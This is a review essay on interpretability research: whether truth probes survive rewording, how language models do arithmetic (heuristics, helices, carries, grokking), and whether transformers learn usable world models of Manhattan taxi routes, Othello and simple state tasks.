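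Haller and colleagues then fitted a line to probe score against average perplexity across the versions of each dataset. A slope of zero would mean that unfamiliar wording made no difference. For Llama-3.1-8B, the two probes and P(True) all had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the original True-False set. The slopes were −0.43 and −0.46 for the probes and −0.64 for P(True). With the non-linear probe, the slope was −0.77 on OpenBookQA and −1.76 on MMLU.

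| Model | True-False, non-linear probe | True-False, P(True) | MMLU, non-linear probe | MMLU, P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | −0.07 | −0.08 | +0.29 | +0.45 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | −0.45 | −0.71 | −1.30 | −1.76 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −0.43 | −0.64 | −1.76 | −1.95 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | −1.53 | −0.37 | −5.30 | −0.92 |
| OLMo-2 13B | −0.62 | −0.70 | −1.20 | −1.08 |

The largest model had the steepest slope with the non-linear probe, so Haller and colleagues suggest that scale may make representations less robust.

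They also repeated the test on only the MMLU questions that the 8-billion-parameter Llama model had answered correctly. Scores were higher, but the non-linear probe's scores fell more steeply, with a slope of −0.67 compared with −0.53 for all questions. This counts against the idea that the decline comes from facts the model never knew. However, they selected questions by the model's answers to the original wording, so the result does not show that the model could still answer the reworded ones.

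Typos, stray punctuation and Yoda's word order lowered scores roughly in proportion to perplexity. Translation lowered them further without raising perplexity. Negation did not lower the retrained probes' scores, and Haller and colleagues conclude that the problem Levinstein and Herrmann found lay with the trained probe. That is right, but a retrained probe can switch from *g + p* to *g − p*. Its success therefore shows that the information survives negation, not that a single representation covers both affirmative and negated sentences. The first premise requires representations that are stable across contexts, and to show that, the original probe must also work on negated sentences.

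### Other reasons for a falling score

Retraining removes one explanation of a low score but leaves several others. The simplest is that some rewordings destroy the information. "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba" has 29 characters, and five random changes could make either name unrecognisable. If a sentence gives the atomic number of hydrogen as 1, changing that digit makes the sentence false, but it is still labelled true. No representation could allow a perfect score on such sentences. This can't be the whole explanation, because adding stray punctuation doesn't change any letters, and Yoda's word order only rearranges the words.

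Haller and colleagues negated and translated sentences automatically and don't report checking the results. If software errors gave a random fraction *e* of the sentences in a balanced set the wrong label, even a perfect representation would have an AUROC of only 1 − *e*. Negation can't have introduced many such errors, since the scores hardly changed. Translation, which had the most puzzling effect, might have introduced many.

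Another possibility is that the probes read the wrong layer or the wrong position in the sentence. Haller and colleagues chose the best layer for the original sentences and reused it for the reworded ones. But Poulis and colleagues found that truth becomes readable in later layers when a sentence takes more work to assess, as a garbled sentence probably does. The problem may be worst for the 70-billion-parameter model. Haller and colleagues tried no layer between 28 and the eighth from last, whereas Bao and colleagues judged layer 33 the best for the same model. Marks and Tegmark also found that the largest Llama-2 model less consistently stored information about a statement at the statement's end, where the probes read.

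P(True) best addresses this worry, because every layer and position can contribute to the model's answer. P(True) also declined in most of the models, which is probably the strongest evidence for Haller and colleagues' conclusion. In the 70-billion-parameter model, though, it declined only about a quarter as steeply as the non-linear probe on True-False. The model computes its answer from its own activity, which must therefore have kept information about truth that the probe missed, at least when the prompt asked for a judgement. This undermines the suggestion that larger models have more brittle representations.

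The slopes are also hard to compare between models. A more capable model usually has lower perplexity, and if rewording raises its perplexity by less, the same loss of score produces a steeper slope. A very flat slope can make a model look robust when its score was low from the start. Haller and colleagues left the smallest Llama model out of their comparison of scale because its original score of 0.59 had little room to fall. The linear probe's slopes for Gemma-3 4B are zero to two decimal places on all four datasets, with standard errors of zero, which may mean that the probe never worked on that model.

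The slopes also don't show a collapse to chance, though Haller and colleagues write in the abstract that representations "collapse". They call the slopes standardised, but a standardised slope with one predictor is a correlation and can't be below −1. One of theirs is −5.30, so the slopes must be in some other unit, and we can't read them as a loss of AUROC. If a probe's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.75, that would be a large loss, but the model's activity would still contain substantial information about truth.

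Representing truth is also different from having knowledge. A model might finish a misspelt sentence about Oranjestad with the right country, yet its activations at the end of a complete sentence with the same misspelling might not reveal whether that sentence is true. Haller and colleagues measure knowledge by whether truth can be read from the activations. They acknowledge that their rewordings are artificial and that natural but unusual paraphrases would be a better test, though these are hard to generate automatically.

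The study shows that truth usually becomes harder to read from a model's activity as the wording becomes stranger. It gives weaker evidence that the model has lost the representation, and it includes no interventions to test whether the model still uses what remains of it.

### How general truth directions are

Later work has mostly varied what a sentence is about, or how hard it is to check, without changing the spelling. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. A probe trained on these statements had an AUROC of 0.82, but one trained on lists of two cities, where comparing the two is enough, scored only 0.57 on the longer lists. Similarly, probes trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. Poulis and colleagues did not examine the models' answers, so in the hardest cases the models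 may not have worked out whether the statement was true.

They also found that putting a question before a sentence changes how the model represents its truth. For simple facts, the truth direction for sentences alone was almost at right angles to the direction for sentences preceded by "Is the following correct?" The question also made truth directions more general. With it, a probe trained on sums with one operation separated true from false facts perfectly, compared with an AUROC of 0.96 without it. Haller and colleagues' two probes read sentences alone, so they may have tested the model under the conditions least likely to make it assess truth.

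According to *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), language models have both general and specialised truth directions. The paper compared definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical truths, along with several kinds of dishonesty. Probes often transferred poorly from one kind to another, but a probe trained on all of them did well, so some direction must work for all of them. Poor transfer between two datasets is therefore weak evidence that no general representation exists. However, editing activity along the specialised directions changed the model's behaviour more effectively than editing it along the general one, so the model may not rely mainly on the general direction even though a probe can read it.

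Some failures of transfer come from the labels. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, had three small models answer trivia questions. They added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained probes to detect whether the added word was correct. They balanced the four combinations of answer (right or wrong) and added word, so that the length or style of an answer could not reveal the label. Without retraining, non-linear probes scored 0.68–0.74 on a second dataset and 0.57–0.68 on a third, which asks about obscure subjects.

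Ordinary probes, trained to label answers right or wrong, did better than these on the original dataset in two of the three models but worse in five of six tests on new datasets. Learning shortcuts would produce this pattern, but the ordinary probes also read a different token, which could have affected the results. Bhandari and colleagues say their results show that the models have some transferable representation. That seems right for these models and datasets, but a score of 0.57 is only slightly better than guessing.

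It is unclear whether these directions represent truth at all. Cheang, Chan and colleagues argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it learned. A false answer based on a strong but misleading association would then produce internal states much like those of a correct answer. If so, typos may lower probe scores by disrupting the recall of a name, and the scores would be weak evidence of how the model represents truth.

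## Narrow rules and general algorithms in arithmetic

A model's representation of addition is easier to judge than its representation of truth, because mathematicians know several procedures that always give the right sum, and researchers can look for each of them inside the model. Nobody can say exactly what a correct internal representation of truth would look like.

A heuristic and an algorithm differ in the range of inputs on which they are correct. Column addition, the method schools teach, works for numbers of any length. The rule that two numbers in the forties add up to something between 80 and 98 is also correct, but it covers few sums and does not by itself give the exact sum.

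Enough heuristics can still match an algorithm over a limited range. Suppose a system has ten rules for the last digit of a sum and twenty for the block of ten that contains it, from 0–9 to 190–199. Two numbers below 100 add up to at most 198, so exactly one rule of each kind applies to every such sum, and the two together identify it. The thirty rules therefore give the right answer to all 10,000 additions, and no test on these additions could distinguish the system from one that runs column addition. The system would fail at 150 + 60, because none of its blocks contains 210.

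### The bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four general-purpose models do arithmetic: Llama-3 8B, Llama-3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They gave each model short expressions such as "226 − 68 =", using only numbers that it represents as a single token and only problems that it solved correctly.

To find the circuit, they patched in the output of one component at a time from another problem, such as 21 + 17. If the component matters, the probability of the original answer *r* should fall and that of the other answer *r′* should rise. They measured both at once:

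$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{q(r')}{p(r')} + \frac{p(r)}{q(r)}\right) - 1$$

where *p* is the probability before the patch and *q* the probability after it, so *E* is zero if the patch changes nothing. In the smaller Llama model, very few attention heads mattered, and the main ones copied the two numbers and the operator to the final position. Feed-forward layers in the second half of the network then produced the answer. When the researchers replaced everything outside this circuit with its average activity, the correct answer kept about 96% of its score. Only about 200 neurons in each of the later layers were necessary, or 1.5% of them.

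They then tried to describe what each of these neurons responds to. For each neuron, they compared the problems that activated it most with the problems that fit a candidate rule. A rule might require the result, or one of the two numbers, to fall in a certain range, leave a certain remainder, or have a certain digit in a certain place. If the two sets of problems overlapped by more than 60%, they counted the neuron as implementing the rule. By this test, 91% of the important neurons implemented a rule. That figure alone is only moderate evidence, since there were many candidate rules and the threshold was fairly low.

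Deleting neurons gave more convincing evidence. Removing all the neurons for one type of rule lowered accuracy on the problems that fit it by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and had less effect on other problems. For a particular problem, removing neurons from several of the rules that fit it lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number from rules that did not. Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the models combine many simple rules, a "bag of heuristics", rather than memorising sums or running a robust algorithm.

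The subtraction 226 − 68 shows how weak rules can combine. One neuron in the Llama model is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180. Suppose three other rules are also active: one for results that end in 8, one for results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, and one for results that leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 7. Each rule adds one point to every number that fits it.

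| Candidate | 150 to 180 | Ends in 8 | Remainder 2 (÷3) | Remainder 4 (÷7) | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 155 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| **158** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **4** |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 179 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 368 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

No single rule gives the answer, but 158 is the only number below 1,000 that fits all four. It would still win without either of the remainder rules. Without the last-digit rule, it would tie with 179. This redundancy helps explain why deleting one type of rule left most answers intact. In a real model, the rules have unequal weights and some neurons fail to respond when they should, so the correct answer can lose. On problems the Llama model got wrong, slightly more rules applied than on those it got right, but their combined push towards the correct answer was a little weaker.

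The rules also seem to be the main mechanism from early in training. Nikankin and colleagues examined saved versions of Pythia-6.9B from 23,000 training steps onwards. The final set of rules built up gradually, and in every version, deleting 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy nearly to zero. They found no sign of an earlier mechanism that the rules replaced. But the finished Pythia model got only 30% of their additions and 4% of their subtractions right, so its training may be weak evidence of how a competent model learns arithmetic.

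### Addition by rotation

The best-understood network that learned a general method is far smaller. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so 80 + 50 gives 17. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

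The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on pairs it had not seen. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on those pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late generalisation grokking.

Nanda and colleagues worked out what the network had learned. It represents each number *a* as an angle *wa*, by storing the cosine and sine of that angle. Here *w* is 2π*k*/113 for some whole number *k*, so counting up to 113 goes round the circle *k* times and returns to the start. The network then adds the two angles using the identities

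$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

Finally, it scores every possible answer *c* by

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the correct answer.

On a single circle, some wrong answers score almost as high as the correct one. If *k* is 14, an answer that is eight too high scores 0.998. The network therefore uses five circles, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The same wrong answer scores −0.99 on the circle where *k* is 35. If all five circles had equal weight, the correct answer would total 5 and this wrong one about 1.4.

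Deleting these five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while deleting all the others slightly improved it. The researchers could therefore track the rotation method during training by measuring the network's performance with only the five frequencies and without them. For the first 1,400 passes, the network only memorised. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the rotation circuit grew steadily, though errors on unseen pairs hardly changed. Accuracy on those pairs jumped afterwards, as the memorised solution faded.

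Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, was probably the main cause, because the rotation circuit needs smaller weights than the memorised answers do. Grokking did not occur without weight decay or some similar pressure. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) likewise describes the network as having two kinds of circuit, one that generalises and one that memorises.

A network can therefore contain both a memorised solution and a general one, and poor scores on unseen inputs do not rule out the general one. But the general solution covers only the numbers from 0 to 112. All of them appeared in training, so only the pairs were new, and the network has no token for 113. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports earlier findings that changing the training settings could lead to qualitatively different mechanisms for the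 same task.

Researchers can easily miss an algorithm, as they did with multiplication on the same kind of clock. Networks learn this task too, but earlier analyses found a dense mixture of frequencies and no clear method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the apparent disorder to the use of a mathematical transform that suits addition but not multiplication. The network effectively rewrites each number as a power of a fixed base and then adds the exponents. On a clock with seven hours, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. With the right transform, there are only a few frequencies and the neurons fall into clear groups. Rules that look disorderly in a language model might also prove simpler under a different analysis, though this is not guaranteed.

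### A helix in language models

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a similar code in general-purpose models. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They described the activity for a number *a* as a mixture of

$$a,\quad \cos\left(\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right),\quad \sin\left(\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right)\qquad\text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

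The circle with period 10 gives the number's last digit, the circle with period 2 shows whether the number is odd or even, and the straight-line term *a* tracks its size. A point that moves around a circle and along a line at the same time traces a helix, so the whole pattern is called a generalised helix.

To test whether GPT-J uses this pattern, they took a prompt with the wrong first number and patched in a helix fitted to the right one. This raised the logit (the raw score) of the correct sum by 7.2, compared with 8.3 when they patched in the real activity. A polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.1. Fitting the helix to numbers in a scrambled order had no effect, so the formula's flexibility alone does not explain the result.

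They then proposed that attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two helices to the final position, that feed-forward layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for the sum, and that later layers convert it into an answer. In some layers, nine terms describing the sum's helix captured the relevant activity better than 27 terms chosen by a standard statistical method.

There is strong evidence that the models represent numbers as helices, but weaker evidence that they add by rotating them. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspected that the middle layers use the same trigonometric identities as the small network, but they could not isolate that step. The helix for the sum also mattered less in the Llama model, the most accurate of the three, and they acknowledge that rotation may be one of several methods.

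Periodic structure in a model's number representations is not enough to show that the model can use it. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found such structure in very different language models, but only certain combinations of training data, architecture, tokeniser and training method produced a form that let a linear classifier separate the relevant groups of numbers. The case for the helix therefore depends on the patching experiments.

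### Two descriptions of the same neurons

The two studies of language models examined largely the same systems and reached conclusions that sound incompatible. Yet a neuron that reads a helix can look exactly like a heuristic. Take a neuron that computes

$$\max\left(0,\ \cos\left(\frac{2\pi(s-5)}{10}\right) - 0.9\right)$$

where *s* is the sum. The cosine is 1 if *s* ends in 5 and 0.81 if it ends in 4 or 6, so the neuron is active only for sums that end in 5. By the method of Nikankin and colleagues, this is a digit-pattern rule. A neuron that reads the circle of period 100 would similarly respond to a range of sums, such as 150 to 180. It would also respond to 50 to 80 unless the straight-line term ruled those out.

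The measurements partly support this reading. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons as waves in *a*, *b* and *a + b*, mostly with the same periods as the helix. Replacing the real inputs with the modelled ones preserved about three-quarters of the performance. Nikankin and colleagues accept that language models use periodic features, but consider them only part of the mechanism, because many kinds of heuristic draw on them.

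"Bag of heuristics" and "general algorithm" are therefore compatible descriptions. Many narrow neurons can jointly carry out a rotation, much as local rules combine to produce a correct Othello board. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) points out that a model can also contain both a heuristic method and an exact one. Researchers still dispute how the model gets from two separate numbers to the properties of their sum. A neuron for sums that end in 5 already depends on both numbers, so some earlier step must have combined them. The heuristics rest on a systematic computation if that step is a rotation, but not if it is another set of memorised cases.

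### The same rules outside sums

In one larger model, part of that step seems to be a memorised table. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) traces how features in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku influence each other as it adds 36 and 59. One path estimates that the sum is near 92. Another has a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", which leads to an answer ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one.

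This method gives the correct sum whenever the model's estimate is within 5 of it. Here the model needs to find the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The last digit comes from the equivalent of a one-digit addition table, which most people also memorise.

The table entry covers few numbers, but the model uses it in different kinds of text. The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in a table of astronomical observations, where one observation began at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes. It is also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began, gives the publication year, 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

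The outputs of such features can also serve as intermediate steps. In (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards answering 9. When other features indicate that the expression continues, the features for 4 + 5 also feed into the multiplication, and the model answers 27. In the terms of the first premise, these features are stable across contexts, take part in the computation and are available to more than one task. The astronomical tables and citations show that the model reuses the features, but these examples came from ordinary text datasets and may resemble the training data, so they don't show reuse on truly new inputs.

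In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) compared how three small Llama-3 models do arithmetic written as symbols, word problems and Python code. The models used many of the same neurons for all three formats. When the 8-billion-parameter model solved a problem in one format but not another, they copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected over 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80–85% of the failed multiplications. Copying random neurons corrected almost none.

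They conclude that failures in one format mostly come from the state of a shared circuit, not from a separate circuit. The experiment may not quite establish this, because the activity they copied may already have contained the answer. They copied it from the final position in layers 16 and above, and a probe can read the answer there by layer 19. In that case, the result would show that the formats represent answers in the same way, but not that they compute them with the same steps.

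Deleting the shared neurons damages performance in all three formats, which is better evidence for a shared mechanism. Only 31% of the shared neurons matched exactly the same types of rule in every format, though the partial overlap was much higher. The reuse is therefore substantial but incomplete. It also does not guarantee equal performance, since the 8-billion-parameter model got 97% of multiplications right in code, 75% in symbols and 65% in word problems.

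### Longer numbers

Large numbers are a better test of whether a model has learned a general algorithm, because enough narrow rules can match an algorithm on small numbers. A rule for results between 150 and 180 does not help with a seven-digit sum unless the model breaks the numbers into pieces and handles the carries between them. A model that relies on a bag of heuristics should therefore fail wherever it has not learned the extra rules in training. Nikankin and colleagues add that models that read numbers one digit at a time might work differently.

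More specifically, a model that relied on the helix alone should get final digits right more reliably than overall size. The last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the numbers being added, so the circle of period 10 would keep working at any size. The circle of period 100, however, gives 45 and 145 the same position, so only the straight-line term separates them. Kantamneni and Tegmark found preliminary signs that this term is noisy in GPT-J, and the model's representation of numbers also changes abruptly at 100.

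Claude 3.5 Haiku's method would run into a similar problem, because its estimate must be within 5 of the true sum however long the numbers are. For ten-digit numbers, that means a precision of better than one part in a billion. Column addition avoids this by starting at the right and carrying one digit at a time. But language models normally write the leftmost digit first, before writing any of the digits that determine its carry.

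Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, examined what happens in Qwen3-4B, which reads and writes single digits, when it adds three ten-digit numbers. At each position the model needs the sum of the digits in that column and the carry from the columns to the right. If *r₁* is the sum of the next column to the right, *r₂* the one after that, and so on, the carry is the whole-number part of

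$$\Phi = \frac{r_1}{10} + \frac{r_2}{100} + \frac{r_3}{1000} + \cdots$$

For 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11, so Φ for the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. The carry is 1, so the hundreds digit is 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 6.

The model's errors suggest that it estimates Φ with noise and then rounds down. Most wrong digits were off by one, and errors were concentrated where Φ was close to a whole number. The noise had an estimated standard deviation of about 0.05. At that level, the model would get the carry wrong about 42% of the time when Φ is 0.99, but almost never when it is 1.5. A long run of columns that each add up to 9 is the worst case, because a single digit at the far right can then decide every carry.

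Wen and colleagues also checked which part of the calculation was failing. The model got 86% of digits right. Combining the true carry with a probe's estimate of the column sum gave the right digit 96% of the time, while combining the true column sum with a probe's estimate of the carry did so 90.5% of the time. The model therefore seems to have a fairly dependable method for adding a column but only an approximate one for carrying. Shifting the model's activations along a direction associated with the carry changed the digit it wrote. Cases near a threshold needed a smaller shift, as the noise account predicts.

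This counts against a simple version of the second premise. The model represents the quantities that column addition needs, and its answers depend on the carry, but that representation is too imprecise for some sums. It is unclear how many sums of this length were in Qwen3-4B's training data, so the errors may not be on sums beyond the range of its training examples. The errors also occur when the model writes the answer directly. If it wrote out the working from right to left, each step would need only one column and the previous carry.

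Transformers can learn a more exact carry. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) trained a small transformer to multiply four-digit numbers, with a space before each digit of the answer. The network used the position of each space to store the carry for the next digit. According to the paper, this result is compatible with the heuristics in large models, because their training data never required them to carry systematically. If that explanation is right, large models struggle with long sums because of their training data and the format of their answers, not because of a limit on what a transformer can represent.

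## World models and whether they carry over to new tasks

The first premise requires representations that are available for new tasks. Researchers call this kind of representation a world model, meaning an internal representation of the states of a domain and how they change, which could be used to answer many different questions. A street map is similar, because people can use it to answer questions its maker never considered, such as how to reach the station when the main road is closed. A list of good routes usually isn't enough for that, even if every route on it is correct. Most of the Othello and arithmetic experiments tested a model on the task it had learned in training, so they are weak evidence about this requirement.

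### Directions through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on directions for journeys through Manhattan, based on records of taxi rides. Each journey listed a starting point, a destination and a series of moves such as N, NE or E. The models received only these journeys, not the real map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One model was trained on shortest routes, another on shortest routes with slightly altered street lengths, and a third on random walks.

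All three models did well by the usual measures. They produced valid routes 96–99% of the time when given new pairs of starting points and destinations, and the model trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97% of the time. Linear probes could identify the current intersection from the models' activity with at least 91% accuracy.

Legal moves are weak evidence of a world model, though. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four that has seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which play continues until the grid is full. A program that chose columns at random would contain no information about the board, but it would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

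Their own test relies on the fact that only the current state determines what can happen next. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, exactly the same continuations should be possible after both. A model has recovered the map if

$$L_{\text{model}}(s) = L_{\text{map}}(q)$$

for every state *q* and every sequence *s* that leads to it, where *L* is the set of continuations that the model or the map allows. A trained model gives every token some probability, so a continuation counts as allowed only if each of its tokens has a probability above 1%.

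The compression score measures whether the model allows the same continuations after two routes to the same state. The distinction score measures whether it finds the continuations that are legal from one state but not from another. A perfect model would score 1 on both. The researchers also tested detours by replacing some of the model's moves with random legal ones that still let it reach the destination.

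| Training routes | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes, no detours | 1% detours | 10% detours | 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Altered shortest | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The models trained on efficient routes failed after minor changes that would hardly affect a driver with a map. The random-walk model performed well until most of its moves were detours. When the researchers instead replaced three-quarters of its moves with the legal moves it gave the lowest probability, it produced a valid route in 51% of cases.

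They also drew the map that each model's routes implied. Even the random-walk model's map had streets that can't exist, such as one labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. They then added random errors to routes from the true map at the same rate as the model's errors. Those routes gave a map much closer to the real one, so occasional random errors alone don't explain the flaws in the model's map.

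The Othello model trained on random games scored well on the test and played almost perfectly after detours, though the one trained on championship games again did badly. Eight general-purpose language models did poorly on a version of the test that used logic puzzles, in which three people must be seated according to clues such as who sits two places from whom. Two sets of clues count as the same state if they allow the same seating arrangements. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the seating, but its compression score was 0.21, and the highest compression score of any model was 0.53. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier.

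### The map inside the taxi model

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internals of the random-walk model and concluded that it gives bad directions mostly because it loses track of its location, rather than because its internal map is wrong.

Researchers found a direction for each intersection by averaging the model's activity there. With these directions, they could identify 99.6% of the intersections at least nine times out of ten. To test whether the model uses the directions, they chose cases where the taxi was one move from its destination and edited the activity to indicate a different intersection, from which the last move would be different. In 93% of 200 such cases, the model chose the move that was right for the edited position. Edits that used the directions of random intersections produced that move only 8% of the time.

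The model also represents streets. When the researchers inserted the direction for an intersection and then gave the model a legal move, the direction for the correct next intersection grew most 77% of the time. A separate circular code represents the bearing of the destination. Deleting it left almost every move legal but cut the success rate on the longest journeys from 94% to 23%.

The model has far fewer dimensions than the more than 4,500 intersections it represents, so their directions overlap. Normally the signal for the true position is strong enough to stand out, but it weakens when a ride has already taken at least 60 moves and still has at least 20 to go. Such states make up only 0.1% of the states in ordinary rides and 5.4% in the test rides, but they accounted for 57% of the rides that left the map. Strengthening the signal for the true position after every move raised the compression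 score from 0.52 to 0.69.

The compression score depends on the distance to the destination as well as on whether a model recognises a place. Beckmann and colleagues kept pairs of routes to the same intersections fixed and moved the destination further away. The score fell from 0.98 to 0.17, although in nearly every case the model's activity still indicated the same, correct intersection after both routes. The model made its errors later, on the long route from the intersection to the destination.

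The 2024 conclusion is therefore too strong for the random-walk model, which has a good map but can't use it reliably in unfamiliar conditions. It is better supported for the models trained on efficient routes. Using the same method, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% and 17% of the intersections in those models. This may understate what the models encode, since the probes in the original study did much better. But training only on efficient routes does little to teach a model where the other streets go.

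Other training choices may matter too. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trained models for six passes through the taxi data because performance had generally not stabilized after one pass, the number used in the original study. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports better compression scores when models learn to predict several tokens at once.

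### The inductive bias probe

The taxi tests still involve giving directions, but in a 2025 study Vafa and colleagues gave models new tasks, using a method they call the inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some generalisations to others when it has little evidence. After watching a few sales at the market stall, one new assistant might conclude that the price depends on the number of apples, and another that it depends on the customer. Vafa and colleagues argue that a model that has learned a world model should prefer generalisations that depend on the state of that world.

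Despite its name, this probe is not a classifier that reads a model's fixed activity. It retrains the model. One of their examples has a marker that moves along a line of five positions, starting at position 1. Each sequence lists steps to the right (R), steps to the left (L) and pauses (P), so R and RRL both lead to position 2. The procedure is as follows:

1. Give each position a random label, 0 or 1.
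2. Take 100 sequences and label each by the position it leads to.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the pretrained model to predict these labels.
4. Record the copy's predictions for other sequences.
5. Repeat with new random labels, for 100 datasets in all, starting from the same pretrained model each time.

Two scores then summarise the predictions:

$$\text{R-IB} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}\{\hat m_D(X_i) = \hat m_D(X_j)\} \;\middle|\; \phi(X_i) = \phi(X_j)\right]$$

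$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}\{\hat m_D(X_i) = \hat m_D(X_j)\} \;\middle|\; \phi(X_i) \neq \phi(X_j)\right]$$

Here φ(*X*) is the state that sequence *X* leads to, and *m̂* with the subscript *D* is the copy of the model fine-tuned on dataset *D*. R-IB measures the extent to which the model gives the same prediction for sequences that lead to the same state, and D-IB measures the extent to which it gives different predictions for sequences that lead to different states. A model needs to do both, since one that predicted 1 for every sequence would have a perfect R-IB but would not distinguish any states.

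Suppose there were only four datasets and four test sequences, with these predictions:

| Sequence | Position | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Dataset 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| RRL | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| RR | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| RPR | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The two sequences for position 2 agree in three datasets, and the two for position 3 agree in all four, so R-IB is 7/8, or 0.875. Pairing each sequence for position 2 with each for position 3 gives 16 comparisons across the four datasets. The predictions agree in 10 of them, so D-IB is 1 − 10/16, or 0.375.

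Vafa and colleagues rescaled both scores before publishing them. Even a perfect model would have a raw D-IB of only about 0.5, because two states with independent random labels have the same label half the time, but the published values go as high as 0.99. The new scale is described inconsistently. In the caption to the results, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. In the appendix, 0 is perfect and 1 is random guessing, but large values are also said to mean a stronger bias towards the state. That fits only the caption, so higher is almost certainly better. The formula isn't given, but the simplest candidates are 2 × R-IB − 1 and 2 × D-IB, which would make both scores in the example 0.75.

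### Grouping states by their legal moves

Vafa and colleagues compared pretrained models with untrained ones, which started from random weights and went through the same fine-tuning. Besides transformers, they tested designs that carry a running summary from each token to the next, such as the LSTM and the newer Mamba-2. On their rescaled measures, some of the results were:

| Model | Line: respects | Line: distinguishes | Othello: respects | Othello: distinguishes |
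|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, pretrained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba-2, untrained | 0.24 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| Mamba-2, pretrained | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

On the line task, pretraining improved both measures for the LSTM and Mamba-2, but only one for the transformer. On Othello, pretraining did not change how well the transformer respected states and made it worse at distinguishing them, even though the pretrained model almost always chose legal moves.

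Vafa and colleagues suspected that the models were grouping states by their legal next moves. Positions 2, 3 and 4 on the line all allow a step in either direction, so a model can predict the legal next moves without distinguishing between them. The pretrained transformer scored 0.46 at distinguishing Othello boards that allowed the same next moves, and 0.63 when the moves differed. Every other design showed the same pattern. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to output the whole board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves.

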